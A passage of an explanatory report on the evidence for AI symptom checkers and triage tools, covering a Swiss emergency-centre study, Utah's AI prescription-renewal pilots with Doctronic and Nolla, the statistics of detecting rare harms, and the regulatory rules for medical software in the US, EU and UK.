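Newer models do ask questions, but often after several paragraphs of reassuring advice, which a sick person may not finish reading. The exception was "Chest hurt", which all three models answered with a list of emergency signs and some questions. The risk therefore seems greatest when the first message sounds harmless.

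With the instruction, the models asked questions before giving advice, but two of the three still didn't ask about the fact that mattered most. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that giving advice first isn't always unsafe. Their test had four cases and no real users, so it shows that newer models still have this weakness, but not how many people it would mislead.

### 2,543 patients in a Swiss emergency centre

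Studies with real patients remove the need for acting, but most of them test older kinds of software. One of the largest, Meer, Rahm and colleagues' *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (2024), tested SMASS, a Swiss symptom checker that asks structured questions about 125 common complaints. From November 2019 to May 2020, 2,543 adults who had come to the hospital in Baden entered their own symptoms on a tablet. They didn't see the recommendation, and staff treated them as usual.

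Three panels of physicians then judged the recommendations in turn:

- One of the five physicians on panel A read each patient's report and set a range of acceptable triage levels. The symptom checker's advice fell below that range in 210 cases (8.3%).
- Both physicians on panel B reviewed those 210 cases. All three reviewers considered the patient under-triaged in 50 (2.0%).
- The five physicians on panel C read the hospital's discharge reports for the 50 and rated whether the advice would have put life or health at risk.

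Panel C never reached a consensus that a case was hazardous. The upper 95% confidence limit on the hazard rate was 0.12%, far below the 1% the team had set in advance. The team also added a looser criterion to its original plan, which required only a majority of the panel. Four cases were hazardous by that criterion, and the upper limit was 0.36%. In one of those cases, four of the five physicians thought a risk to life or health "rather likely", but the case did not count as hazardous under the stricter criterion because the fifth disagreed.

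Meer and colleagues say that the three panels overcame disagreement between doctors, but the panels did this by letting any one of the first three doctors clear a case. Suppose the advice to a patient was dangerous and each doctor independently had an 80% chance of noticing. All three would notice only about 51% of the time (0.8³), so nearly half of such cases would never reach panel C.

The first two panels also depended on the symptom checker's report, so they had no way to learn about an important symptom if the checker failed to ask about it. Nobody compared the advice with the discharge reports of the 2,493 patients who didn't reach panel C, although that comparison was the best chance of finding a serious illness that the questions had missed.

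A German study of 378 emergency patients, which Meer and colleagues discuss, shows how much the definition of hazard matters. It tested a different symptom checker and found under-triage in 34 patients (9.0%), close to the 8.3% found by panel A in the Swiss study. But it classed 20 patients (5.3%) as potentially in danger, compared with 0.16% in Baden by the majority criterion. Although the products and patients differed, the Swiss study's repeated filtering probably explains much of the more than 30-fold difference.

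The Swiss result is still good evidence that the software rarely gives advice that several doctors would all call dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about use at home. SMASS recommended immediate care for 68% of these patients and self-care for only 3%, so it had few opportunities to send someone home wrongly. The study also excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment or couldn't use a tablet, and only about 11% of the centre's visitors took part.

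Meer founded and runs the company that makes SMASS, and one of the 12 panel members also had ties to the company. None of the company's employees helped conduct the trial, and an independent statistician analysed the data.

### Who checked for harm?

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* looked for prospective studies that tested any AI triage tool with real patients. It found only four, and all of them tested tools that used fixed rules or decision trees. The table shows how each study judged the advice.

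| Country | Patients or visits compared | Reference label | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 877 patients | Nurse's assessment | 17.2% |
| Canada | 581 patients | Physician's assessment | 2%, counting only potentially harmful misses |
| Netherlands | 126 patients | Telephone nurse's advice | 11% |
| United States | 16 emergency visits | Emergency visit within 48 hours | 12.5% (2 of 16) |

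None of the four assessed adverse events or followed patients over time. According to the review, no study reported serious harm from the tools, but this is weak reassurance because nobody looked for it systematically. The Dutch team found no life-threatening symptoms among its 14 under-triaged patients. The Finnish team reviewed 21 critical assessments and found no threat to patient safety, but its reported safety rate of 97.6% counted many answers as safe even though they were less urgent than the nurse's. By the usual definition, the rate would be about 83%.

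The Canadian study, *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage*, also compared the software with the patients' own decisions. It estimated that the software's advice could have caused harm in 2–3% of encounters. Several of the urgent cases the software missed were injuries to the hands or feet. The software recognised all ten emergencies, but ten cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of up to about a quarter, at 95% confidence.

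More recent work has started to look at what patients do after receiving advice. Cotte and colleagues compared patients' intentions with the care they went on to receive after using an AI symptom checker. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* that they found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of health services. Measuring how patients use services comes closer to the aim of triage than measuring agreement with a nurse, but a few patients can still come to harm when use is appropriate on average.

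The evidence from real patients is thinner for language models. In a study in the *Lancet*, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched live. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

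The doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set beforehand, though with only 98 conversations the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. They corrected or added to as many as six conversations. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it. All the patients already had an appointment, so the chatbot didn't have to decide whether they needed one, and the study can't provide an under-triage rate.

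A much larger study covers people who did want to know where to go. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 assessments from 2025 on the public website of the symptom checker Symptomate, where users could choose between a questionnaire and a chat with a language model. The logs record the advice and what users said they would do next. They don't include a clinician's assessment or medical records for the same people, so they can't be used to count how many had an emergency that the software missed.

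## Utah's pilots and the rules for releasing medical software

Regulators often have to decide on a product before there is good evidence from real patients. In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system, from the telehealth company Doctronic, asks patients about a medicine they already take and decides whether to renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. In October a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne.

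Prescription renewal is a different task from triage, but it raises the same question of whether agreement with clinicians on past cases shows that a system will be safe for new patients. Renewals also involve a triage decision, because the AI must pass risky or unclear requests to a physician. Failing to do so is an error much like under-triage.

### The 500 visits behind the Doctronic pilot

Doctronic reported to the state that its AI's treatment plans had a 99.2% match with clinicians' plans in 500 urgent-care cases. Utah officials said this comparison helped inform their decision to go ahead, according to Medical Economics (2026).

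*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI's notes with clinicians' notes for 500 patients who sought help online in March 2025 for problems such as sinusitis and flu. Each patient first chatted with the AI, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. The researchers used an OpenAI model, which they call GPT-4.0, to compare the two notes. It classified the plans as compatible in 496 cases and the main diagnoses as the same in 405 (81%).

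The team used a language model to judge whether the AI and the clinician agreed. People checked some of these judgements while the team was developing the model's instructions, but a physician reviewed only the 97 pairs of notes in which the model had found different main diagnoses. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 pairs and the clinician's in nine, but could easily tell which note was the AI's.

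As in Verily's earlier study, the clinicians had seen the AI's conclusions before reaching their own. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, raises the same objection to a study of 102,059 virtual visits. Clinicians in that study chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time, but they had seen the list first.

One of the published examples shows how loose a match could be. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI's leading diagnosis was a viral infection, and it suggested a test for strep throat, with antibiotics if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and decided to treat her for it straight away. The model classified the two plans as matching.

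Hayat and colleagues, who all own shares in Doctronic, acknowledge that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy". They didn't follow the patients up. The study covered only non-emergency visits, so it provides little evidence about how often the AI would miss an emergency.

The study's biggest gap is that it did not test renewals. The most dangerous error in a renewal is to continue a medicine that the patient should stop or take at a different dose. Doctronic's list of 192 permitted medicines includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Good advice about a sore throat is weak evidence that the AI will notice when a patient's failing kidneys have made their usual dose unsafe.

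### Three phases without a pass mark

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to review each prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

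The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but not what result would be good enough. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, but it gives no figure either. Doctronic and the state can therefore decide after seeing the results whether they are good enough, whereas Verily had to report a failure because it had set limits in advance.

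Results from the first five months show why a number would help. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the AI had acted alone, about six or seven of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that a physician disagreed with (0.72 × 0.09 ≈ 6.5%). The 91% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 99.2%, since the task and the judges were different, but it is much more relevant to whether the AI should renew prescriptions alone.

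Some of those disagreements may have been trivial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, says that Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But physicians were still approving every renewal, so the lack of incidents shows only that the AI and the physicians were safe together. The sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review.

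### What 100 or 500 clean cases can rule out

Nolla's tool uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions to choose a treatment from a preapproved list. It is limited to adults and to topical treatments such as creams, and it excludes severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, a physician checks a sample each week.

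By the rule of three, if 100 patients had no harmful errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit would be about 0.6%, or 600 people if 100,000 later used the tool. The next table gives the chance that a harm would not appear at all. Its last column covers the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases.

| True rate of the harm | No case in 100 patients | No case in 500 | No case in 1,250 |
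|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 88% |

The first 100 patients would probably reveal a mistake that affects one person in 50, but even the first 500 would probably not include a case of a severe allergic reaction that affects one in 1,000.

These figures also assume that the reviewer notices every harm. A physician who reads a prescription on the day the AI issues it can't see a reaction that starts two weeks later. The physician may also miss that the "acne" was another disease if the photograph was misleading. If reviewers notice 80% of harmful errors, finding none in 500 patients rules out only rates above about 0.75%, rather than 0.6%.

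Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. If the true figure is 96%, the chance of 100 prescriptions without a disagreement is about 2%. The state will therefore almost certainly see disagreements, and it needs a rule for deciding which are serious enough to stop the pilot.

The third stage is the weakest at finding individual errors. If Doctronic's AI makes ten dangerous renewals and physicians review a random 5% of all renewals, there is about a 60% chance that they review none of the ten. If they review 10%, the chance is still about 35%. It would be better to review every renewal of the riskiest medicines, such as blood thinners, and sample the rest. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation, but that model might miss the same things as the AI it is checking.

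Complaints and reports of harm are another safeguard, and the state's terms for them seem to have improved. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for its system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from doing this and provides for auditors vetted by the state.

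### What regulators ask of triage software

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the tool in Nolla's pilot is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. The same questions apply to triage software, and the answers depend on the country.

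The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but only if it is for health professionals who can check the basis of its advice. The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, but the limit to professionals is in the statute, so software that advises patients remains outside the exemption. In practice, the FDA has still left many symptom checkers unregulated. Its 2022 policy on device software includes questionnaires that recommend a suitable type of health facility among the low-risk functions for which it doesn't intend to enforce the rules. The maker of such a product may therefore not need any study. If the FDA does require a review, the evidence needed depends on the product's use and risk, and no general rule makes a vignette study enough.

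The European Union's 2017 medical device regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. For these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence. The manufacturer can rely on non-clinical tests alone only if it justifies why clinical data would not be appropriate. That seems hard to argue for triage advice, because its effect depends on what patients do with it. A vignette study can support an application but will rarely be enough on its own.

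The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 follow older European rules that let the makers of many symptom checkers declare their own products compliant, as in Babylon's time. The NHS adds two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the products. Both require a record of hazards and a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risks are acceptable, overseen by a qualified clinician. Neither sets a minimum accuracy. A vignette study can show that the software recognises a heart attack, but the safety case must also cover hazards such as a patient misreading the advice.

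General chatbots mostly escape these requirements because all three systems define a medical device by its intended use. The preamble to the EU regulation states that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in healthcare. A disclaimer isn't always enough to exempt a product, because the FDA can also consider how the company advertises it, and the UK regulator doesn't accept "not a medical device" if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. But if a company makes no such claims, nobody has to test its chatbot before release, even though it can give the same advice as a regulated symptom checker and bad advice would be just as dangerous to a person with chest pain.

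### A new version needs its own evidence

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Doctronic's system has more than 100 cooperating agents that run on language models, and a change to any of them could alter its decisions. The 500 visits took place ten months before the pilot began. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic promises to update guidelines and safety settings regularly and to use clinical outcomes in training, but the proposal sets no test that a new version must pass.

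Updates also weaken the evidence from a staged release. If Nolla changed its model after 100 error-free patients and then treated another 400 without an error, only the last 400 would count as evidence about the new version. The upper limit on its error rate would be 3/400, or about 0.75%.

Since late 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer states in advance what it may change in its software and how it will test each change. It can then make those changes without a new application. In the EU, the manufacturer must tell its notified body about substantial changes it plans to make. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to assess the risks of a modification before they release it.

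A sensible minimum for triage software would be to run the old and new versions on the same cases and have clinicians read every answer that changed. The average score can stay the same if an update corrects five missed emergencies but causes five new misses. The developer should then test the new version on new cases, and return to closer review for a while after release.

### Release early or run trials first?

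The best argument for early release is that the existing service is often poor. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. When considering whether the AI should need access to patients' health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise compared the pilot with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription, rather than with an ideal consultation. An AI that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than a clinician's hurried approval, and a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a medicine they need.

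In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they said they had learned about only after it went live. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board urging it to preserve physician oversight. Stanford Law School adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for preventive care, a benefit that would disappear even if the AI made every renewal correctly.

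State officials refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of the first phase, provided the reviewers don't start approving the AI's decisions out of habit. It doesn't apply to the later phases, when patients can receive the medicine before anyone has checked the decision.

Neither side can yet show whether patients are better off. The state office reported no robust evidence of benefit after three months, and the pilot has no control group. Utah could create one by randomly assigning some requests to the AI, with a physician's approval, and the rest to the usual process. Comparing the two groups would show within months whether fewer patients run out of medicine and whether more of them stay on the wrong dose.

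But a trial of realistic size would not show whether the AI causes rare harms either. It would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 in 1,000 patients to 2 in 1,000. There is therefore reason to delay the AI's independence until a trial has measured the common outcomes, but only monitoring after release is likely to find the rarest harms.
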